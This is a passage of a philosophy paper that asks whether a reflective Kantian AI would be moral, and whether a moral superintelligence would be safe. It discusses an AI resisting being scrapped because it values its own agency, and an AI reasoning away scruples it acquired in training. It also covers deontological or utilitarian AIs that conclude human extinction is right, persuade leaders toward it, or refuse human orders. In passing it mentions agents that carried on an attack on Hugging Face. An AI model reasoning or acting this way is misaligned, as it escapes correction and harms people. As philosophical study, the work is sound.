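Wright (2023), in *Humanity Compatible*, argues that a machine today may have several "incentives" that pull it towards different measures of success, but that it can't choose which of them to take as its reason for acting and just does whatever best satisfies those measures. Wright, a Kantian, denies that such machines have autonomy in Kant's sense, but she also takes seriously Russell's warning that a highly capable machine with fixed objectives could escape our control.

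A wanton is an agent that does not care which desires move it. The paperclip maximiser is not quite a wanton, because it would resist engineers who tried to give it a love of forests. But it would resist only because the new desire would lead it to make fewer paperclips. It can therefore protect its motives as strongly as any human being does without ever asking whether they are good.

Corporations show that something can pursue goals on a large scale without having a human mind. The philosopher Christian List compares AI systems with "group agents" such as companies and states, because both are non-human agents that pursue goals and can change the social world. A company can keep records of what it believes, set targets and revise plans that fail. Tobacco companies kept selling cigarettes for decades after their own scientists had linked smoking to cancer.

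Corporations are mixed evidence about AI, though, because they rely on reflective employees for much of their skill, and those employees can refuse orders or leak documents to a newspaper. An AI wouldn't need to have such people inside it. If a corporation's success depends on its employees' ability to reflect, an unreflective AI might be less capable than the comparison suggests, but if their scruples mostly hold the corporation back, the AI might be more dangerous.

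### Whether a dangerous AI has to be an agent

A Kantian can accept all these examples and deny that they involve agents in the full sense. That may be the right way to use the word "agent", but it would not protect anybody. Hooker and Kim say that a mosquito doesn't act, because nobody could reasonably credit it with reasons for biting, but the malaria that mosquitoes spread kills roughly 600,000 people a year.

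Sanwoolu (2025) makes a similar point in *Kantian deontology for AI*, while agreeing that AI systems lack the free will and rational autonomy that Kant required. A falling rock can kill someone, banking software can pay out money by mistake, and a sniffer dog can miss a drug shipment. None of these is a moral agent, but what they do matters morally. These examples are accidents and failures, whereas people worry about an AI that succeeds at the wrong thing. *What might superintelligences value?*, a 2015 essay on Oxford University Press's blog, is closer to this worry. It allows that the values of rational agents might converge, as Kantians hope, but suggests that a "myopic machine" could be extremely good at manipulating its surroundings without being a rational agent.

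The philosopher David Enoch named this kind of objection in a 2006 paper. Suppose Korsgaard shows that nothing counts as an agent unless it aims to constitute itself as one. Someone might reply that he doesn't care about being an agent and is content to be a *shmagent*, which is very like an agent but lacks that aim. If he has no reason to be an agent, it's hard to see why he should care about the standards that agents have to meet. Similarly, a chess player has to aim at checkmate, but a person who moves the pieces around to make a pretty pattern isn't making a mistake, because he isn't playing chess.

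Korsgaard's defenders answer that a person can't quit agency the way they can quit a chess game. Only an agent asks for a reason to be an agent, so a human being who claims to be a shmagent is already acting as an agent.

This is a serious reply to a human sceptic, but it does little for people threatened by a machine. Enoch's shmagent gets into difficulty because he joins the debate and asks for reasons. A machine that built weapons or took over power stations might never ask for a reason. Its builders are certainly agents, but that would not make the machine one. Kantians could say that the machine had no authority to do what it did, but it would not need authority to cause harm.

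### Whether long-range plans require a unified self

Kantians have a better answer, based on what an agent needs to get things done. A system trying to overpower humanity would probably have to carry out a plan over months and settle conflicts among its aims along the way. If it pursued one aim on Monday and a conflicting one on Tuesday, it would keep undoing its own work. So it would need to be unified in some way, and Korsgaard argues that people unify themselves by reflecting on their motives and choosing among them.

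In an earlier paper on personal identity, Korsgaard argues that a person has to regard herself as one agent because she has to decide what to do, and that her unity doesn't depend on a soul or any other deep fact about what she is made of. Someone who wants both to stay at home and to go out can't do both, because she has only one body. She also can't finish a degree unless she expects her later self to carry on with it.

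Korsgaard (2008), in *Self-constitution in the ethics of Plato and Kant*, contrasts two pictures of how reason and passion produce action. In Hume's "Combat Model", they are separate forces that struggle for control. In the "Constitutional Model", which she finds in Plato and Kant, they have different jobs, like the parts of a government. Passions make proposals, and reason decides whether to adopt them. She thinks only the constitutional picture explains why an action belongs to the person and isn't just an event inside her. *Agency and Responsibility*, a discussion of her views, quotes Korsgaard's related argument that if every decision were a one-off, nothing would distinguish her acting from a series of impulses that happened to work through her body.

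Current AI systems do have trouble staying on course. Hägele and colleagues found that the longer models worked on a task, the larger the share of their errors that came from inconsistency. Anyone who wants an AI system to run a project for a year will have to solve this problem, and reflection may be the solution.

But there is a simpler way to settle conflicts, which is to give each aim a fixed weight. Suppose that an AI wants paperclips and staples, and scores each plan by this formula:

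score = 0.7 × paperclips + 0.3 × staples

It has to choose among three plans for the same steel:

| Plan | Paperclips | Staples | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Make only paperclips | 100 | 0 | 70 |
| Make only staples | 0 | 100 | 30 |
| Make both | 80 | 60 | 74 |

Suppose an AI wants to make both staples and another product, and gives staples a weight of 0.3. It will make both, and as long as the weights stay the same, it will make the same choice tomorrow without needing to ask whether staples deserve that weight. Korsgaard would say that the result is only the outcome of a contest between two desires and doesn't belong to an agent, but the AI could still run the factory smoothly.

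A Kantian could object that the real world doesn't come with a list of plans and scores. An AI trying to gain power would meet situations that its weights didn't cover, and would have to work out what it wanted. Chalmers allows some room for this objection. He is sure that goals can be separate from reasoning in limited systems, but he doesn't think it's obvious that designing machines this way is an effective route to advanced AI.

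For this objection to close the gap between a capable AI and a moral one, Kantians would have to show four things:

- **Fixed aims are not enough.** No set of weights, habits or instructions could hold a plan together for long enough to threaten humanity.
- **The missing ingredient is reflection on final goals.** An AI that only ranked its aims, or asked which interpretation of them fitted best with its other aims, would still fail.
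- **Reflection of this kind leads to moral principles.** An AI couldn't unify itself just as well around a bad principle.
- **The AI would act on those principles.** It would not merely recognise their authority and then do something else.

The first claim has some support but is far from established. The second is harder to defend, because a general who gives up a battle to win the war adapts to new situations without questioning the war. An AI could also stay on course with outside help, such as a written plan that it rereads every morning. Researchers could test the second claim by giving agents conflicting aims and increasingly long projects. If the agents that succeeded usually began to question their aims, and preventing this made them fail, the Kantian case would be much stronger.

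Unity also comes in degrees. Korsgaard, in *Animal Selves and the Good*, says that an animal can have a more or less unified self. An AI might therefore be unified enough to carry out a takeover without being unified in the way Kantian morality is supposed to require.

The third claim is controversial even for human beings. The *Critical Notice of Christine M. Korsgaard Self-Constitution* treats showing that the principles of practical reason lead to the principles of morality as a separate task for Korsgaard. Cummiskey (2011), in *Korsgaard's Rejection of Consequentialism*, asks why a unified agent couldn't be a consequentialist, someone who judges actions only by how good their results are. Consequentialists can be decent people, but if unity is compatible with either of two serious moral theories, it may also be compatible with a life organised around something worse.

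Plato himself describes such a life in the *Republic*, where one obsessive desire rules everything else in the tyrant's soul. He thinks the tyrant is wretched and his soul is in chaos. Plato may be right, but real tyrants have sometimes held power for decades.

### An AI that values only itself

An AI that does reflect in the way Korsgaard describes might still stop too soon. Korsgaard imagines a lawyer whose rich client has apparently left his money to medical research. The lawyer then finds a later will that leaves everything to a worthless nephew, who will spend it on beer and comic books. She could easily destroy the later will. The thought disgusts her, but she has read Hume and knows where her disgust comes from. People disapprove of injustice because it is usually harmful, and this injustice would be secret and do only good. She may decide that her disgust is misplaced and try to ignore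 it.

Reflection has weakened one of the lawyer's scruples, and it could do the same to an AI's. An AI that acquired an aversion to theft in training might notice where the aversion came from and conclude that it had no reason to respect it. Korsgaard answers that the lawyer should keep reflecting and ask why usefulness should move her either. That is a fair demand to make of a human being who is willing to reflect as far as possible, but an AI might run out of time or have no inclination to continue.

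If the AI does continue, it may conclude that its own rational agency matters. It then has to take the most disputed step in the argument, which is to conclude that everyone's agency matters. Korsgaard reports that readers have never been able to see why someone couldn't value only her own humanity.

Korsgaard admits that consistency alone doesn't commit a reflective agent to morality. If my humanity gives me reasons, then by the same logic yours gives you reasons, but I need not share them. Many American slaveholders demanded liberty for themselves and wrote eloquently about its value. They were able to reflect, and they knew that the people they enslaved wanted to be free.

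So Korsgaard turns instead to Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that there can't be a private language. Suppose that I invent a word for a sensation that nobody else could ever identify. Whatever use of the word seems right to me will then *be* right, so I can't misuse it, and a word that nobody can misuse has no meaning. Korsgaard thinks that reasons are similar. I can fail to do what I have reason to do, so a reason is a kind of law that I give myself, and other people must be able to give me such laws too.

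Korsgaard's examples make this more persuasive. If someone calls your name in the street, you can walk on, but you will feel that you are ignoring them. She says that we seem to need a reason to ignore other people's reasons, not a reason to consider them. She imagines an egoist objecting that this shows only how sensitive humans are to one another.

Korsgaard replies with an argument from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. If you are tormenting a stranger and he asks how you would like it, you realise that you would resent it and would think your tormentor had a reason to stop. You can't hear his words as mere noise. She concludes that by understanding him, you have already acknowledged that he is someone, just as you are.

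But someone can understand a reason without sharing it, as the advertiser who exploits parents' guilt does. The stranger's question also works only on someone who would resent such treatment. An AI could want a tormentor to stop, and do everything in its power to make him, without thinking that he had any reason to. Even if people take one another's reasons into account by default, a machine might need a reason to do so.

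Even an AI that shares reasons with some others may exclude people. This could be true of language models, which might seem better candidates for Kantian agency than paperclip maximisers because developers train them to respond to what people ask. During the Hugging Face attack, one agent treated another agent's objection as a reason to drop its plan to email a dataset's owner. But most of the agents carried on with the attack itself, to which Hugging Face would obviously have objected.

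An AI that came to value its own agency but reflected no further could be more dangerous than one that had never begun to reflect. The coffee robot protects itself only for the sake of the coffee, so it wouldn't object to being scrapped if a better robot were ready to take over. An AI that valued its own agency as an end in itself would object even if its makers promised that another robot would do the job.

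## Whether a moral superintelligence would be safe for humanity

Suppose that an AI gets past all these obstacles, gives up its bad goals on reflection and ends up with goals that really are moral. According to premise 5 of the dilemma, people then have nothing to fear from it. This premise needs an argument, even though moral people don't usually kill anyone, because a moral theory that works well enough for human beings might have alarming results if the agent following it could rearrange a galaxy.

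### Extinction as a moral conclusion

Müller and Cannon think that some arguments favour human extinction as the ethically best outcome. They mention an evolutionary framework as one source of such arguments but do not spell any out. They say that if an AI ended humanity because this was the most ethical thing to do, we should probably not call it a "risk".

But something can be justified overall and still be a risk to the people who lose by it. A reservoir may be worth building to supply a city with water, yet farmers in the valley it would flood are at risk of losing their homes. The dilemma is meant to show that no AI threatens humanity's existence, and an AI with excellent reasons for ending humanity would be a counterexample.

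Müller and Cannon add that someone could regard extinction as the best outcome and still, being human, feel sad about it, but that people who warn about AI do not take this position. Häggström replies that they overlooked a passage in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* that comes very close to taking it.

Bostrom considers a superintelligence built to work out what is objectively right and do it. He asks what it might do if hedonistic utilitarianism were true, so that an act is right if and only if no other available act would produce a greater balance of pleasure over suffering. The AI might convert everything within reach into "hedonium", the arrangement of matter that produces the most pleasure. Human brains are an inefficient way to produce pleasure, so we would probably all die.

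Bostrom suggests a compromise: convert almost everything to producing pleasure, but leave a reserve, say the Milky Way, where humans and animals could flourish for billions of years. A hundred billion galaxies would still be converted, so the reserve would reduce the total pleasure by only about one part in a hundred billion. He is inclined to prefer this option. He admits that preferring it means not putting morality above everything else, but thinks one can still give morality great weight.

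Häggström (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, doubts this. The choice affects only the Milky Way, so he thinks that what happens in other galaxies is irrelevant, just as a murderer can't excuse himself by pointing out that billions of other people are still alive. Someone who chose the reserve might be choosing 10<sup>24</sup> thriving beings over 10<sup>45</sup> even happier ones, which by utilitarian standards would be far worse than any other wrong ever done on Earth. Häggström nevertheless admits that he shares Bostrom's preference for the reserve.

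A participant in *Superintelligence 24* (KatjaGrace, 2015), an online reading group on Bostrom's book, was "mildly shocked" by Häggström's objection. The participant argued that people might reasonably keep one galaxy in case the AI was still unsure about morality, or in case the universe was infinite and a finite amount of extra pleasure made no difference to the total. The second reason is weaker because, as another participant replied, if finite amounts made no difference, no finite action would matter.

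A more practical problem with the reserve is that somebody has to make the AI leave it alone. Häggström points out that people would face Bostrom's choice only if they could still decide the AI's values. If the Moral Realism Tall Order were true, they couldn't, because a superintelligence would follow objective morality whatever they wanted. The strongest argument for premise 4 therefore rules out the compromise that might make premise 5 true.

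Some utilitarian AIs would also object to the reserve. Häggström imagines an AI that finds that every sentient being suffers more than it enjoys. The best possible total of enjoyment minus suffering is then zero, so the AI would try to exterminate all sentient life, including any in the Milky Way. He thinks evolution could have deluded us about how happy we are, even though most people report being fairly happy.

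### Whether people ought to resist

Dung remarks that if human extinction were morally good and a moral superintelligence set out to cause it, we probably ought not to resist. D’Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, gives four reasons for putting human safety first.

Two of his reasons depend on uncertainty. Extinction is irreversible, so people should not accept it while they have any doubt that the AI has the right moral principles and applied them correctly. There may also be no moral truths, in which case our interest in surviving would be a stronger reason than any moral rule the AI was following.

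The other two reasons could apply even if the AI were right about morality. People may have good non-moral reasons to prevent extinction, such as the plans it would cut short, and impartial morality may not be the whole of ethics. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined benevolent, fair-minded aliens who understand us well and conclude that their part of the universe will never improve until we are gone. He thought it would be right to fight them, out of something like loyalty to humanity.

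The reasons based on uncertainty are harder to dismiss. Dung's remark is about a case in which extinction really is good, but nobody facing such an AI could be sure they were in that case. Loyalty is a more controversial reason, because people have also defended terrible things out of loyalty to their nation or race. *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, a draft paper by Bostrom (2024), suggests that caring only about humans and other life from Earth may be objectionable, much as selfishness is in one person. Premise 5 is doubtful whoever is right, because the question of whether to resist would arise only if the AI already threatened people.

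### An AI that follows duties

The hedonium case depends on a theory that judges actions only by their results. Deontological theories, of which Kant's is the best known, do not base duties mainly on results, and they usually include strong duties not to harm anyone. An AI that followed such a theory might seem much safer.

D'Alessandro argues that a moral superintelligence need not be safe for humanity. Many contemporary deontologists are moderates, who hold that the reasons against harming are much stronger than the reasons for benefiting, but not infinitely stronger. On this view, it is wrong to kill one person to save one other, but it may be acceptable to kill one to save a million.

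This sounds humane, but it has an odd consequence for having children. Creating a person causes somebody to experience both pleasure and pain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a life contains 90 units of pleasure and 10 of pain, and that harms count ten times as much as benefits:

moral value of creating the person = 90 − (10 × 10) = −10

Creating this person would be wrong even though their life would contain nine times as much pleasure as pain. Unlike the philosopher David Benatar's better-known argument against having children, this argument does not assume that most lives are very bad.

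An AI that accepted the conclusion might only refuse to help anyone have children, since deontologists usually think that a duty not to do something applies to one's own actions and does not require stopping others. But D'Alessandro imagines an AI that expects people to use it to settle other galaxies or mass-produce digital minds. It would then share responsibility for creating perhaps 10<sup>23</sup> or 10<sup>38</sup> beings. If it thinks its duty is to minimise the wrongs it commits over its whole existence, then painlessly killing the roughly 10<sup>10</sup> people alive now is, in his words, "an easy choice". Several philosophers defend the underlying principle that one should violate a few rights now if this is the only way to avoid violating more later.

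The AI could avoid all this by switching itself off. D'Alessandro replies that people would probably replace it with a more willing version, which the AI might regard as a future self. Engineers tired of systems that kept shutting themselves down might also have made it unable to do so.

A more scrupulous AI, which would not commit a wrong now to prevent worse ones later, could still try to talk humanity into dying out. It might need to persuade only a few leaders, who could then persuade or coerce everyone else. D'Alessandro would count this as a catastrophe even if people agreed to it, just as a suicide under severe pressure can be a tragedy.

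Engineers could weaken the asymmetry. If harms counted only twice as much as benefits, creating the person in the example would have a value of 90 − 20 = 70, and the AI would not object to people having children. But the closer the two weights are, the more the AI's morality resembles the kind that leads to hedonium.

Other deontologists follow John Taurek, who denied that the number of people harmed makes a moral difference. Some of them would choose whom to save by flipping a coin weighted by the number of people on each side. D'Alessandro notes that if an AI had to choose between human extinction and the death of half the population, this method would give only 2:1 odds against extinction.

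These cases show that an AI could follow a respectable moral theory and still be dangerous, but not that this is likely. To conclude that it should kill everyone, the AI would have to weigh harms very heavily, feel responsible for what people will make it do, and interpret its duty as minimising its own future wrongs. Most human deontologists would take that conclusion as a sign they had made a mistake. D'Alessandro agrees, but says we can't rely on an AI to have the same common sense. If a superintelligence did have it, its safety would come from its willingness to doubt its moral theory rather than from the theory.

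### The Kantian reply

Kant held that one must never treat a person merely as a means, but always also as an end. An AI that followed this rule would not weigh 10<sup>10</sup> deaths against 10<sup>23</sup> births, because the rule forbids sacrificing the people alive now for a better future. It would refuse to turn them into hedonium for the same reason.

D'Alessandro mostly sets such strict theories aside because many philosophers find their consequences unacceptable. They forbid, for example, killing one innocent person even to save a million. In an AI, though, that rigidity could be a great advantage, because an AI that would not kill one person to save a million would not kill eight billion to increase the amount of pleasure in the universe.

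He sees a possible loophole in Korsgaard's interpretation of Kant. She allows special principles for dealing with evil, under which a person may lie to a murderer who would otherwise make her honesty "a tool of evil". An AI that thought procreation monstrous might see people as similarly evil and disable them in self-defence. But this stretches her point a long way, because she defends lying to a murderer, and people who want children are not trying to murder anyone.

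Risk is a more serious difficulty. Almost anything an AI might do, such as driving an ambulance, has some chance of killing someone. If it had to avoid every such chance, it could do almost nothing. Engineers might allow actions with a risk below some threshold, but sometimes every option would be above it. The AI would then have to count lives after all, to see that a thousand deaths are better than extinction.

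People could also lose everything without anyone using them. D'Alessandro imagines an AI that legitimately acquires much of what civilisation needs to survive and refuses to sell it at prices people can afford. Kant recognised a duty to help others but left people some freedom to decide how much to help.

Kant's rule protects all persons, and some AI systems might be persons. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Bostrom and Carl Shulman consider digital minds that could benefit enormously from small amounts of resources, or whose moral status might be higher than ours. Ignoring their interests could be a moral catastrophe, but respecting them naively could be disastrous for humanity. If digital minds vastly outnumbered us, equal respect for every person might not leave humans enough to live on.

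The Kantian reply is still the best reason to think that a moral AI would be safe, because Kantian morality forbids killing people for the greater good. But the reply works only if the AI's morality is Kantian. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) points out that anyone who relies on intelligent AIs being moral must also assume that the true moral claims are good for humans when AIs apply them.

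### Becoming moral in time

Even an AI that was certain to end up with harmless, moral goals could destroy humanity before it acquired them. None of the authors discussed here develops this problem, though some hint at it.

If Dung is right, an AI could overpower humanity without being superintelligent. But the Tall Order gives reason to expect moral goals only in an AI intelligent enough to discover moral truths. An AI might therefore be capable of irreversible harm for some time before it could see why it shouldn't cause it.

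People can also reform too late. John Newton, who wrote the hymn "Amazing Grace", captained slave ships before becoming a clergyman. He published an attack on the slave trade in 1788, more than 30 years after leaving it. His change of heart was real and helped the campaign for abolition, but it did nothing for the people he had already carried across the Atlantic.

The danger depends heavily on how long an AI takes to acquire good goals. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI with bad goals has a 2% chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe in any given month. If it takes six months to acquire good goals, the chance of catastrophe before then is 1 − 0.98<sup>6</sup>, or about 11%. If it takes five years, the chance is 1 − 0.98<sup>60</sup>, or about 70%. An AI that was sure to become good eventually could therefore still be very dangerous.

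Häggström pictures an AI's goal as a moving point and asks where it might come to rest. The goals it has along the way also matter, because people would have to live through them. A paperclip maximiser that foresaw a change in its goal might also use up as much steel as it could before the change, much as Petersen's Hortense plots against her Tuesday self.

An AI might develop moral goals before it became powerful enough to be dangerous. Language models could discuss ethics fluently long before they could run a factory, and an AI that cared about people while it was weak might continue to care as it grew stronger. People could also keep an AI contained until it had finished reflecting. But their safety in the meantime would then depend on the containment, and the dilemma was supposed to show that an AI able to reflect would be no threat even without it.

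### Moral, harmless and obedient

People who hope for "good" AI may mean that it would be moral, harmless or obedient. A moral AI does what is right. A harmless AI, in the sense that matters here, does not destroy humanity. An obedient AI does what the people in charge tell it to do. These qualities can come apart:

| AI | Moral | Harmless | Obedient |
|---|---|---|---|
| An abusive chatbot that ignores instructions but can't affect anything outside a laboratory | No | Yes | No |
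| An AI that turns everyone into hedonium against their wishes, if utilitarianism is true | Yes | No | No |
| A weapons system that exterminates humanity on a dictator's orders | No | No | Yes |
| An AI that refuses a government's order to design a plague | Yes | Yes | No |

To succeed, the dilemma must establish that AI would be harmless. Its premises about reflection establish at best that AI would be moral, so premise 5 has to show that moral AI would be harmless.

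A superintelligence wouldn't have to be obedient to be safe for humanity, since it could ignore every order it received and still leave people in peace. In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) likewise treats aligning AI with human values and controlling it as separate issues, although control is the most obvious way to achieve alignment.

Morality and obedience may conflict. In *Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)*, Schwitzgebel (2025) argues that if AI systems were persons, designing them to subordinate themselves to human interests would be ethically equivalent to creating a race of slaves, even if they were content. A moral AI might agree and refuse to help build such systems. Totschnig's hope of coexistence fits an AI like this better than any plan that depends on its obedience.

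D'Alessandro would prefer an AI that was safe but possibly immoral to one that was moral but possibly unsafe, at least until we know much more. But he gives safety priority only when the risk of catastrophe is large enough. For example, he leaves open whether people should build an AI that would kill five people while perfecting a technology that would dramatically improve human life, even though such an AI might be unsafe by many reasonable standards.
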